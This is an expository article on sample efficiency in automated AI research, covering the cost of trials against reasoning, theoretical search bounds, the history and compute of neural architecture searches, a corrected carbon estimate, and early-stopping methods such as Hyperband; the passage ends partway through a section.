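# Sample efficiency in automated AI research: running trials versus reasoning about models

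## Trials, reasoning and the cost of a search

In automated AI research, sample efficiency is how good a result a search method reaches with a given number of experiments. The method searches for improvements to an AI system, such as a new arrangement of a neural network's layers, a better training recipe or faster code. *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (White, Zela and colleagues, 2021) traces the automatic design of neural networks back to at least the 1990s and its revival to 2017. Language models have since taken over much of the work of proposing designs. Finding out how good a design is still usually means building and training it, which can take hours or days on expensive chips. A method that needs ten experiments where another needs a thousand is therefore worth having, provided the saving isn't offset by expenses left out of the comparison.

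The work is a loop in which a person or a program proposes a design, builds it, runs it, measures the result, and uses that result to choose what to propose next. Each proposed design is called a candidate. A trial consists of building a candidate, running or training it, and measuring its score, and it is the part of the loop that takes the most computing time. The search space is the set of candidates a method can propose, and it is usually far too large to test in full. White and colleagues worked with four standard spaces, the smallest containing 15,625 network designs and the largest about 10^53. Training one network from the smallest space took about five hours on the graphics processor (GPU) they used, so training all 15,625 would take almost nine years on one such GPU.

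In *TasteVal*, a benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), an AI model or a human expert only proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, until the run has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. This division separates experiment compute, the computation used to run trials, from the resources used to reason about them. Most reports combine the two.

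Search methods differ in how they divide their effort between running trials and reasoning about candidates. Trial-based search learns which candidates are good mainly by running them, while model-based reasoning judges candidates before a trial. The sample-efficiency gap between two methods is the ratio of the trials, or the experiment compute, that they need to reach the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn's compute multiplier, which compares AI models with human experts, is one such ratio.

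### Three things called model-based reasoning

The phrase covers practices that have little in common except their timing.

Theory of the network means predicting how a candidate network will behave from its mathematics, such as whether signals will fade or explode as they pass through the layers. Nobody has a theory that predicts the final accuracy of a realistic network, so practitioners use quick calculations with some theoretical motivation, which White and colleagues call zero-cost methods. Such a method needs no past trials. It passes one small batch of data forward and backward through the network and computes a statistic, such as how strongly the network's internal responses to different inputs correlate.

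A surrogate is a statistical model, such as a set of decision trees, a Gaussian process or a small neural network, that estimates the score of a design nobody has run. To build one, researchers train a number of candidates in full, record each design with its score, and fit the model to those records. Each prediction typically takes less than a second, but collecting the data takes much longer. White and colleagues note that surrogates often need hundreds of fully trained networks as data. At five hours each, 200 networks take about 42 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day).

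A language model's judgement is based on the text and code it was trained on. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, gave models a description of a machine-learning task, a report on its data and two candidate programs, and asked which program would score higher. The better of the two models in their main test was right 61.5% of the time, a real but weak improvement on the 50% expected from guessing.

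The word "model" can be misleading because papers use it in different senses. White and colleagues reserve "model-based" for surrogates, while Zheng and colleagues describe a language model's judgement as an "implicit world model", so it helps to check which sense applies in a given paper.

Most real systems mix trials with reasoning. A surrogate is built from trial results, and searches that rely on one keep refitting it as new results arrive. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that drafts programs, discards those the language model predicts will do badly, and runs the rest. In *LLM Performance Predictors are good initializers for Architecture Search* (2023), a language model estimates how well some architectures will do, a small, fast predictor learns to reproduce those estimates, and an architecture search uses the predictor. This cut search time by at least 16% compared with an earlier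 method. Even blind mutation relies on the assumption that good designs tend to resemble other good designs. It is easiest to see how useful such an assumption is in problems where exact counting is possible.

### Twenty yes/no choices

Suppose a design consists of 20 yes/no choices, such as whether to include a layer or shuffle the data, and exactly one combination is best. Each trial returns the exact number of choices that match the best combination, but not which ones match. Theorists call this problem OneMax, and *Playing Mastermind With Constant-Size Memory* (2011) points out that it is also the game of Mastermind with two colours.

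An exhaustive search would have to test 2^20 = 1,048,576 designs. Stopping at the first perfect score would halve that on average, but would still take about 524,000 trials.

Mutation and selection, the simplest form of evolutionary search, starts from a random design. It makes a copy in which each of the 20 choices flips with probability 1/20, runs the copy, and keeps it if it scores at least as well. The last steps are the slowest. With one wrong choice left, a trial succeeds only if it flips that choice and leaves the other 19 alone, which has a probability of about 1 in 53. For n choices, this last step takes about e·n trials, where the factor e ≈ 2.718 comes from the chance of leaving everything else alone. With k wrong choices left, the wait for an improvement is roughly e·n/k trials. These waits add up to a total on the order of e·n·ln n, or about 160 trials for n = 20. Carvalho Pinto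 and Doerr (2018), in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, quote a more precise formula that begins e·n·ln n − 1.89n and comes to about 130.

At this mutation rate, 36% of the copies in those 130 trials are identical to their parent, and scoring them again adds no information because the score has no noise. Skipping them reduces the expected count to about 83. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr observe that theoretical papers usually count these trials while practical programs avoid them, so two accurate reports on the same method can differ by that much.

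Changing one choice at a time, in order, needs at most 21 trials. The searcher runs any starting design, flips the first choice and runs again, keeps the change if the score rises or undoes it if the score falls, and then moves on to the next choice. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, gives this bound of n + 1 for every score in which each choice helps or hurts regardless of the others. The method saves trials by using the fact that one test then settles each choice. If the searcher flips single choices at random instead, the expected count rises back to nearly 60, because the search keeps retesting choices it has already settled.

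Each trial returns one of only 21 values, so four trials can produce at most 21^4 = 194,481 different sequences of scores, too few to tell 1,048,576 designs apart. No method can therefore guarantee the answer in fewer than five trials, and running the winner to confirm it takes one more. The best known strategies need about 2n/log₂ n trials when n is large, or roughly nine here. Doerr recounts that Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi came within a constant factor of this number in 1963 by running a batch of random designs and then computing which combination fits all the scores. All the reasoning in their method happens in that computation, which a count of trials leaves out.

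### Noise, and choices that depend on each other

Scores from real trials are noisy. Training the same network twice from different random starting weights gives different results, and the difference is sometimes larger than the improvement one hoped to detect.

Suppose each score in the 20-choice problem has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, equal to the effect of one choice. A searcher who runs the starting design and its 20 one-choice variants once each will misjudge each choice with probability 0.24 and set about five of the 20 wrongly. Running each of the 21 designs 16 times reduces the chance of any mistake to below 5%, but takes 336 trials, more than twice as many as blind mutation needed without noise.

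Better planning recovers most of the loss. In a balanced set of 32 designs, each choice is set to yes in 16 designs and no in the other 16, with every other choice spread evenly across the two groups. The difference between the group averages then estimates the effect of that choice alone, as precisely as a separate test of 16 runs against 16, and the same 32 trials serve all 20 comparisons. Agricultural statisticians worked out plans like this in the first half of the twentieth century. These plans assume that the choices act independently.

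Noise affects mutation and selection differently, since a lucky score lets a worse design replace a better one. *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2018) reports a sharp threshold for bell-curve noise. The number of trials grows no faster than some fixed power of n while the variance stays below 1/(4 log n), but faster than every fixed power once the variance exceeds that threshold by any constant factor. The result concerns large n and should not be read too literally at n = 20, where it would put the threshold at a standard deviation of about 0.29 points. *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes* (2017) proves that repeating each measurement and averaging lets the method tolerate more noise. Keeping several designs at once also helps, and *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024)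 recounts results in which populations that grow only with the logarithm of n are enough. Both remedies require extra trials. The best human researchers in Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark ran extra trials at the start, measuring the run-to-run spread in their first experiment and later ignoring any single-run gain smaller than it.

Interactions between choices also make a search harder. The best learning rate for a network depends on how many examples it sees per step, so testing either setting alone can mislead. In a problem theorists call LeadingOnes, the score counts only the unbroken run of correct choices from the start of a fixed order, so a correct seventh choice earns nothing while the third is wrong. For n choices, mutation and selection needs about 0.86n² trials, or about 340 when n is 20. A searcher who knows the order can repair the first wrong choice each time and finish in 11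 trials on average. One who does not know the order and flips one choice at a time until the score improves may need as many as 211.

Doerr's survey also covers "jump" functions, in which near misses look like failures. In the mildest version, a design with 19 correct choices scores zero. A searcher who changes one choice at a time and keeps only improvements gets stuck at 18. To escape, mutation has to flip both remaining wrong choices in a single trial and leave the others alone, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Someone who knows the rule can learn more from the same trials, because a zero one change away from a design that scores 18 can only mean 19 correct. The 21-trial sweep therefore still works from nearly any starting point.

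If every design scores zero except the best one, a failed trial rules out only the design tried. No method then beats trying designs in random order, which takes 524,288 trials on average. Only knowledge from outside the search, such as a theory that rules out most designs beforehand, could help. Real research problems lie somewhere between this case and the one where the 20 choices affect the score independently, and nobody knows in advance where a given problem lies.

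### What to count

The number of trials suits theory because it doesn't depend on hardware. But it treats a ten-minute run of a small model and a full training run as equal, although they differ in price and in fidelity, meaning how closely a cheap trial resembles the full one. The count also tends to leave out failed runs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 8,000 programs for a broadcast-planning task. Only 4,898 of them produced a usable score, but the others cost money too.

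Counting trials also leaves out the time spent thinking, and Doerr gives an extreme case. The task is to find the largest group of mutual acquaintances among n people. A method can use n(n − 1)/2 trials to ask about every pair and one more to submit its answer. Before submitting, it has to work out the largest group, which can take exponentially long with every known algorithm but adds no trials.

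GPU-days give a long trial more weight than a short one, but they are comparable only between similar chips. The number used can also depend on coding skill. In Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, the budget runs down at the full rate whenever GPU activity is above zero, even if the program leaves most of the chip idle. Counting floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications of training, removes the difference between chips but doesn't measure speed. Two networks with the same operation count can take very different times to train if one spends longer moving data in and out of memory.

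Both measures make a surrogate look more efficient than it is if they leave out the work of preparing it. White and colleagues therefore report an initialisation time and a query time for every predictor. Initialisation time covers all preparation, including training the networks that supply the predictor's data, and query time is how long each prediction takes afterwards. A surrogate has a long initialisation time and a short query time, whereas extrapolating from the first part of a training run needs no preparation but takes minutes or hours for each prediction. Which method takes less time overall depends on how many candidates one wants to judge.

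Tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, measure how much reasoning a search uses. Oved and colleagues found that one proposal in an evolutionary search used about six times as many tokens as asking the same model for a fresh program, which is good reason to distrust comparisons that give each method the same number of proposals. But a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model, and token counts leave out the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn's measure leaves out the reasoning instead, since they cap GPU time and let the model under test write as much as time allows.

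Dollars give a common unit for GPU time and language-model tokens. Oved and colleagues decline to use them because prices per token change. Dollar costs also depend on engineering details unrelated to research skill. Jaffe and Sherburn report that a minor change to how their software reused stored prompts cut the tested model's bill about fivefold without affecting its results. Their best-performing model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282 per run on average, with GPU time priced at $2.50 an hour. Forty GPU-hours at that price come to $100, so most of the $282 was spent on language models.

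Anyone with a deadline cares about elapsed time, which depends on whether trials run in series or in parallel. The 32 balanced designs can all run at once on 32 chips, but mutation and selection has to wait for each result, because the result determines which design to copy. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that a longer run and a larger cluster are not interchangeable, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning while a larger cluster only fits more experiments into each round. Doerr notes that a search forced to run its trials in parallel can need far more of them. Even so, it may finish sooner than a serial search.

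### When extra reasoning pays

The bookkeeping fits in one line:

total cost = trials × cost per trial + cost of reasoning

Write N for the number of trials, c for the cost of each and R for the cost of reasoning, so that the total is N·c + R. Suppose some extra reasoning costs ΔR and cuts the trials needed for the same score from N₀ to N₁. The total changes from N₀·c + R to N₁·c + R + ΔR, so the extra reasoning pays when

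ΔR < (N₀ − N₁) · c

and it breaks even when a trial costs c* = ΔR / (N₀ − N₁).

In the 20-choice problem, blind mutation needs about 130 trials and the one-at-a-time sweep needs at most 21. If a language model can establish that the choices are independent for $20, its reasoning saves about 109 trials. It breaks even if each trial costs about 18 cents, which is the price of a little over four minutes on an H100 at $2.50 an hour.

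If each trial takes one minute and costs about 4 cents, mutation costs $5.42 in all. The reasoned search costs $20.88, made up of 88 cents for trials and $20 for reasoning. That is nearly four times as much, so mutation is the sensible choice when trials are this cheap.

When trials are expensive, the reasoned search becomes the cheaper method. Zheng and colleagues give nine hours as the upper end for one run on a common benchmark for machine-learning agents, which comes to $22.50 at the same hourly price. Mutation then costs $2,925 and the reasoned search $492.50. Even if the reasoning failed four times in five and the searcher had to fall back on mutation each time, trying the reasoned search first would still cost less on average than using mutation alone.

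The condition is different for surrogates, because building one mainly requires running trials. If B trials go only into fitting the surrogate, then ΔR is roughly B·c, the cost per trial c cancels from both sides, and the condition becomes B < N₀ − N₁. A higher c strengthens the case for asking a language model but not for building a surrogate, unless the surrogate's data come from trials that the search would have run anyway or that serve several searches.

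Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that could not go idle during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It used GPU time 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary version, but the 95% confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain. Each run cost 53% more in total. If spending is spread evenly over a run, reaching the same score costs about 11% more (1.53/1.38) than with the ordinary version. But each of these experiments used a single GPU. If every experiment occupied a large cluster, the same efficiency gain would save more money than the extra thinking costs. The extra thinking adds almost no time, because the model does it while it would otherwise be waiting for a result.

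## Architecture search that trains every candidate

The first programs that designed neural networks could test every candidate because the networks were tiny. The best known is NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen presented in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002). It is a form of neuroevolution, which breeds networks by mutation and selection. NEAT starts with networks that connect inputs straight to outputs. A mutation can change the strength of a connection, add a connection, or put a new neuron in the middle of one. New structures compete mainly with similar networks, which gives them time to improve. Evolution also sets the connection strengths, so a trial runs the network on its task without training it. NEAT needed about 3,600 trials on average to solve a standard control problem, balancing two poles on a moving cart, and each trial was a brief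 simulation.

An image classifier can have millions of connection strengths, and setting them takes hours of training on labelled pictures. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers at Google ran searches that each trained thousands of candidate classifiers this way. These searches are the extreme case of relying on trials in automated AI research.

### A network that proposes networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network to design others. Their controller is a small recurrent network, which generates a sequence one item at a time, basing each item on those before it. For every layer of the classifier it is designing, the controller selects a filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each) and a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). It also selects which earlier layers feed their output directly into the new one. These options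 alone allow about 5 × 10^58 different 15-layer classifiers.

A second program builds the proposed classifier and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. It measures accuracy on 5,000 other images from the collection. The reward is the cube of the best accuracy from the last five passes. Cubing widens the gaps between good candidates, so accuracies of 0.90 and 0.92 become rewards of 0.729 and 0.779.

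The controller learns by a rule called REINFORCE. After a batch of m candidates, it shifts its parameters θ in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | earlier choices; θ) · (Rₖ − b)

Here aₜ is the t-th choice made for candidate k, P is the probability the controller gave that choice, Rₖ is the candidate's reward, and b is a moving average of past results. If b is 0.75, the update makes every choice in the candidate with a reward of 0.779 slightly more probable, and every choice in the one with 0.729 slightly less probable. Subtracting b reduces the noise in the update without biasing it. But all the choices in a candidate get the same credit, so a good filter size in a bad network becomes less probable along with everything else. It takes many trials to separate the effect of the filter size from that of the rest of the network.

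Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The controller's best 15-layer design misclassified 5.50% of the test pictures. When they also let the controller choose strides (the distance a filter moves at each step), the larger search space led to a slightly worse design, with an error rate of 6.01%. For their best result, they manually fixed the positions of two pooling layers, which shrink the image, and grouped the other layers into blocks of three. The controller's design then had an error rate of 4.47%, which fell to 3.65% after they added 40 filters to every layer. The best human design built on a similar scheme had an error rate of 3.74%, and a variant with a further human refinement had 3.46%.

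In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues had the controller design only two modules, called cells, which takes 50 choices in total. The researchers decided how to stack copies of the cells into a full network, called NASNet. Cells found on CIFAR-10 also worked on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A large stack reached 82.7% accuracy there, 1.2 points above the best published human design. A then unpublished human design had also reached 82.7%, but it needed nearly twice as many operations per image.

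### Evolution with a limited lifespan

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, kept NASNet's search space and replaced the controller with evolution. Their procedure needs no second network to train:

1. The program builds 100 random architectures, trains each for 25 passes through the data, and records its accuracy. These form the population.
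2. It draws 25 members at random and takes the most accurate of them as the parent. This is the tournament.
3. It copies the parent and makes one random change, which either swaps one operation in a cell for another or reconnects one input. About one copy in twenty stays unchanged. The program trains the copy and adds it to the population.
4. It discards the oldest member, however accurate that member is, and returns to step 2 until it has trained 20,000 networks.

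The tournament favours good designs without letting one take over immediately. The best member of the population has about a 22% chance of entering a given tournament (1 − 0.99^25, since the draw allows repeats). Each member survives for 100 rounds, so a design that stayed the best throughout would leave about 22 offspring. One of the ten best members becomes the parent in 93% of rounds.

Tournament selection usually removes the worst member of a sample, so a network that scored well by luck can stay in the population and be copied throughout the search. Ageing removes the oldest member of the population instead, so an architecture lasts only if copies of it keep scoring well when the program trains them afresh. Real and colleagues conjecture that this is why ageing helps. They tested the idea in an artificial search space where noise was the only difficulty, and ageing did better than the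 usual method. It also tended to do better in small experiments on real images.

"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" compared evolution, a reinforcement-learning controller and random search, running each five times with 20,000 networks per run and the same training code. Evolution reached half its final accuracy in roughly half the time the controller took. By the end the two had similar accuracy, both ahead of random search, though the evolved networks needed fewer operations. The best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, had an error rate of 3.34% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.41% for a NASNet of about the same size. On ImageNet, at similar size, AmoebaNet-A reached 82.8% accuracy and NASNet 82.7%. A much larger AmoebaNet-A set a record of 83.9%, but nobody had trained a NASNet of that size. Replacing the controller with evolution therefore made the search faster and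 simpler but hardly changed the quality of the networks it found.

### Evolving a Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) reported the first architecture search on the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. The researchers scored candidates on English–German translation, where one full training run takes 300,000 steps, or 10 hours on a TPU v2, a Google chip built for neural networks. They looked for a faster test, using part of the data or stopping runs very early, but found none that predicted the full result well enough.

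The main search trained candidates in stages, starting with 60,000 steps each. After 5,000 candidates, the average score of the population became a hurdle, and later candidates that beat it got another 60,000 steps. After 5,000 more candidates, a second hurdle was added, and those that passed it got a further 120,000 steps. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates never passed the first hurdle. The search used 979 million steps, compared with the 3.6 billion needed to train every candidate for the full 240,000.

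The search space held about 7 × 10^115 designs, and the researchers included the Transformer itself in the starting population. At the size used in the search, the winning design scored 28.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 27.7 for the Transformer. At the largest size, the lead shrank to 0.2 points. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that the winning design is about 1.3 times as fast as the Transformer for the same quality.

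### What the searches cost

| Search | Networks trained | Processors | Days | GPU-days or TPU-days | Processor-hours per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 800 K40 GPUs | 28 | 22,400 | 42 |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 500 P100 GPUs | 4 | 2,000 | 2.4 |
| AmoebaNet | 20,000 | 450 K40 GPUs | about 7 | about 3,150 | 3.8 |
| Evolved Transformer | 15,000 | 270 TPU v2 chips | about 5 | about 1,360 | 2.2 |

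The figures in the first row are the least certain. Zoph and Le gave no duration for their search. The 28 days come from Zoph and colleagues, who multiplied them by 800 GPUs and mislabelled the result, which is in GPU-days, as "GPU-hours". A survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives two weeks instead, which would halve the total. For NASNet, the main text gives 500 GPUs and the appendix 450, and *SNAS* (2018) lists the search at 1,800 GPU-days. The duration of the Evolved Transformer search is calculated from its 979 million steps, at 10 hours per 300,000 steps.

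NASNet's search used less than a tenth of the GPU-days of the first search, even though it trained over 50% more networks. The saving came entirely from shorter training time per network, because each network was small and trained for 20 passes over the data instead of 50, on a faster chip.

The table also leaves out most of the work around each search. After the NASNet search, the researchers trained the best 250 designs to completion to find the winner. Real and colleagues compared methods in 15 runs that add up to about 47,000 GPU-days, excluding the runs they used to tune each method. Before their main search, So and colleagues tested their procedure on six set-ups, with three searches each. At up to 446 million steps per search, those tests come to roughly 11,000 TPU-days, eight times the figure in the table.

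### A carbon estimate that was 88 times too high

The Evolved Transformer search became widely known for its supposed carbon emissions. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated them at 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including fuel.

"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" estimated the electricity used by the Evolved Transformer search. From the published figures of 979 million steps and 10 hours per 300,000 steps, it correctly calculated about 32,600 hours on one TPU. To estimate the electricity, it converted this to 274,120 hours on a machine with eight P100 GPUs, or 84 hours per 300,000 steps. That is how long the original large Transformer took to train on such a machine, but the search trained much smaller networks,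 each on a single chip.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, traced the error to the assumption that the search trained full-size models. They calculated that this made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. For Google, the emissions estimate was 88 times too high, which implies a true figure of about 3.2 tonnes. The remaining factor of nearly five comes from Google's more efficient hardware and data centres and its cleaner electricity, not from the search method.

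All three people who wrote *The Evolved Transformer* also signed the correction. They had records that outsiders lacked, but they also had an interest in a low estimate. The size of the error is easy to check without Google's data. If each TPU drew a generous 500 watts, with the same allowance for cooling that Strubell and colleagues used, the search would have consumed about 26,000 kilowatt-hours, a twenty-fifth of their estimate. Their own price table contained a warning sign, since it put the cost of the search at no more than $146,848 on TPUs but as much as $3.2 million on GPUs.

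Patterson and colleagues add that the result of a single search can be used many times. Using the Evolved Transformer instead of the ordinary one cut emissions from training Meena, a Google chatbot, by 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what they say the search emitted. That comparison leaves out 11,000 TPU-days of preliminary searches, which would add about 26 tonnes if they emitted carbon at the same rate. Meena's saving would still exceed the total, but by a much smaller margin.

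### Random search as a control

Suppose someone picks architectures at random from the same search space and trains them with the same recipe. If these architectures perform almost as well as those found by an elaborate search, the search algorithm has contributed little, and the credit belongs to the people who designed the space and the recipe.

The Google teams ran this control themselves and found that searching had a modest advantage. In Zoph and Le's experiment on English text, the controller's best designs beat the best random ones. Zoph and colleagues found a gap of just over one percentage point on CIFAR-10 after short training runs. They noted that this gap was smaller than in the earlier work and took that as a sign that their search space was well constructed.

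Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar made random search a serious competitor in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019). They used the search space of DARTS, a popular method that adjusts the architecture by gradient descent. One version of their random search trained candidates separately and stopped the weak ones early. Another judged random candidates with a single set of shared weights. On CIFAR-10 the second version averaged an error rate of 2.85%, against the 2.76% published for DARTS. On a standard text benchmark it did slightly better than DARTS, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.7. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.)

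In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2020), Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci ran eight search methods on five image datasets. They compared each method with the average of architectures drawn at random from its own search space and trained in the same way. Many methods barely beat that average, and the largest gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points. They also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space, and all of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. Switching from the simplest training recipe to the most elaborate one raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points for the same architectures.

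The training recipe had the same effect in NASNet's own results. Adding cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training picture, reduced the error rate of a small NASNet from 3.41% to 2.65%. This 0.76-point reduction is about ten times the difference between NASNet and AmoebaNet-A at similar size.

Human knowledge shaped the search space just as directly. Zoph and colleagues chose its 13 operations because they were common in published networks, and ran preliminary experiments to find a space that worked well. Requiring every cell to repeat the same design greatly shrinks the space, and *Automated Deep Learning* (2021) notes a continuing debate over whether it excludes too much. In effect, human researchers had already ruled out most bad designs through years of trials that are not included in the count of 20,000.

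The controls by Li and Talwalkar and by Yang and colleagues mostly concern cheap methods in narrow spaces. They don't prove that the large searches were useless, and few groups had the resources to repeat those. In a wide space, by contrast, nearly all random designs are poor. To test search under these conditions, So and colleagues removed the Transformer from the starting population and began with random designs. Those searches ended at an average perplexity of 5.23 after about 6,000 candidates each, compared with 4.50 for searches that started from the Transformer and 4.75 for the unaltered Transformer. On that budget, evolution could improve a good human design but could not find one as good from scratch.

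### Evolving the learning algorithm itself

In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang, So and Le tried to remove most of this built-in knowledge. Each candidate is a whole learning algorithm, written as a short program in three parts. One part sets up the memory, another makes a prediction, and the third uses the right answer to adjust the memory. Each instruction applies one of 65 basic mathematical operations, such as adding two vectors or drawing a random number. The search begins with empty programs and uses the same ageing evolution as AmoebaNet. Its mutations insert or delete an instruction, rewrite one of the three parts, or change what an instruction reads or writes.

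Ten instructions allow 65^10, or about 10^18, sequences of operations, before counting the choice of memory locations. Almost none of these programs learn anything, so most trials give the search little guidance and it needs an enormous number of them. Each trial must therefore take very little computation. The researchers used tiny tasks, such as telling apart two classes of CIFAR-10 pictures after compressing each picture to between 8 and 256 numbers. One ordinary processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, so it would need at most ten seconds to test as many candidates as the whole NASNet search.

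Evolution did much better than random search, and its lead grew as the tasks became harder. Starting from nothing, it arrived at a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent, then added refinements including input noise and weight averaging. The final program classified 84.1% of test pictures correctly, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network designed by hand. This is good evidence that trial-based search can invent a working learning method with little help. It also shows how much help people normally give, since the search had to rediscover gradient descent in two-layer networks, which had been standard since the 1980s.

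### What replaced these searches

Most later methods avoid training each candidate from scratch by scoring many candidates with one set of shared weights or predicting their scores with a surrogate model. In many recent systems, a language model writes the changes that evolutionary search used to make at random. *Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022) describes successors to the Evolved Transformer that use shared weights or reduce the search space to its most important options.

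Gradient-based search is far cheaper than training every candidate. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) reports a search that cost about $1,250 on eight GPUs, while the Evolved Transformer search cost up to $150,000 and took about 874 times as many update steps. The cheaper search found a design that did slightly better in three of four comparisons.

In 2019, So and colleagues rejected shortcuts that avoid training every candidate. Two leading methods needed too much memory at the model sizes the team wanted, and none of the shortcuts could easily start from the Transformer. The team also cared more about finding the best final architecture than about saving compute, and evolutionary search held the record on images at the time.

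Evolution with real training runs continued for a while. *Primer* (2021) describes a search by So and other Google researchers over the basic operations inside a Transformer, again starting from the existing design. The search took about 1,146 chip-days, somewhat less than its predecessor. It found a model that trained 4.2 times as fast as the original Transformer at the same quality, in the later comparison where the Evolved Transformer trained 1.3 times as fast. Most of the gain came from squaring the output of one activation function and adding a small convolution inside the attention layers, which a programmer can do in a few lines of code.

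## Making each trial cheaper

Stopping weak candidates early saved the Evolved Transformer search almost three quarters of its training steps. Other methods save far more by stopping weak candidates sooner, sharing one set of trained weights among all candidates, or testing small models and extrapolating to large ones. These methods reduce c, the cost of a trial, in the cost formula N·c + R, and often allow more trials (a larger N) for the same money. They also lower the fidelity of each trial, so a search may select a candidate that does well only in cheap tests.

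### Successive halving

Successive halving trains many candidates briefly, discards the worst half, trains the rest further, and repeats until one is left. Karnin and colleagues proposed it in 2013 for bandit problems, in which a gambler has a limited number of pulls to find the best of several slot machines. Kevin Jamieson and Ameet Talwalkar applied it to tuning learning algorithms in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015).

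Many versions keep a third of the candidates instead of half. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, give a schedule that starts with 81 candidates and allows each at most 81 passes through the training data:

| Round | Candidates | Passes per candidate | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

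The five rounds take 405 passes, or 297 if survivors resume from their saved weights instead of starting again. Training all 81 candidates in full would take 6,561 passes, and 405 would be enough for only five full runs. Five random candidates have a 23% chance of including one from the best 5% of the search space, compared with 98% for 81 candidates.

A good candidate in the first round helps only if it survives the early cuts. Li and colleagues show that two candidates are certain to be ranked correctly once each one's current loss is within half the gap between their final losses of its own final value. For example, if two networks will end with error rates of 5% and 6%, each has to be within 0.5 percentage points of its final rate. Short runs are therefore enough to rule out a much worse candidate, but close rivals need long ones. The good candidates most often lost to early cuts are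 slow starters, such as a network with a low learning rate that would have finished ahead.

The searcher also has to choose the number of candidates, n. For a fixed budget B, each candidate gets B/n on average, so more candidates means less training before the first cut. The best n depends on how quickly scores settle, which is usually unknown at the start.

### Hyperband

Hyperband avoids that choice by running successive halving several times with different starting points, called brackets. With the same limit of 81 passes, Li and colleagues list five:

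| Candidates at the start | Passes before the first cut | Candidates trained in full | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 1 | 405 |
| 27 | 3 | 1 | 324 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 243 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 | 324 |
| 5 | 81 | 5 | 405 |

The last bracket is ordinary random search, which protects against misleading early scores. Together, the five brackets test 128 candidates in 1,701 passes, as many as 21 full runs would take. Someone who knew the best bracket in advance could run it alone, using a fraction of those passes.

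In a small test on handwritten digits, the bracket that starts with 27 candidates did best, and Hyperband did nearly as well. Li and colleagues then tuned eight settings of an image classifier on three datasets, giving each method the equivalent of 50 full runs. Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search, and after the equivalent of five full runs it often matched what other methods reached with 50. On CIFAR-10 and one other dataset, however, repeating the most aggressive bracket worked much better than running all five as a safeguard. On the third dataset, a surrogate-based method with early stopping beat Hyperband.

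That result suggests combining the two ideas, since Hyperband draws its candidates at random and doesn't use the results from one bracket to choose candidates for the next. *Hyperparameter optimization in deep multi-target prediction* (2022) describes a successor that starts with random candidates, fits a surrogate once it has enough results, and uses the surrogate to choose the rest.

A program can also judge a run without waiting to compare it with others. *AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) describes an agent that edits training code and tests each edit for five minutes. Every 30 seconds, the program fits a curve to the loss so far and stops the run if the predicted final score is too poor. If 55% of runs are bad and stop after 38% of their time, the average run takes 66% of its full length, which allows about 1.5 times as many runs in the same time. Jain and colleagues report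 the same inputs but only 1.35 times as many runs, and they say they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, a model whose weights Anthropic has not released. The idea is sound, but I would not rely on their measurements.

### Testing algorithms on fewer problems

Some searches design algorithms, such as a rule for packing items into bins, rather than networks. A language model writes each candidate, and a trial runs it on dozens of test problems. A trial takes less compute if it runs a weak candidate on only a few of them.

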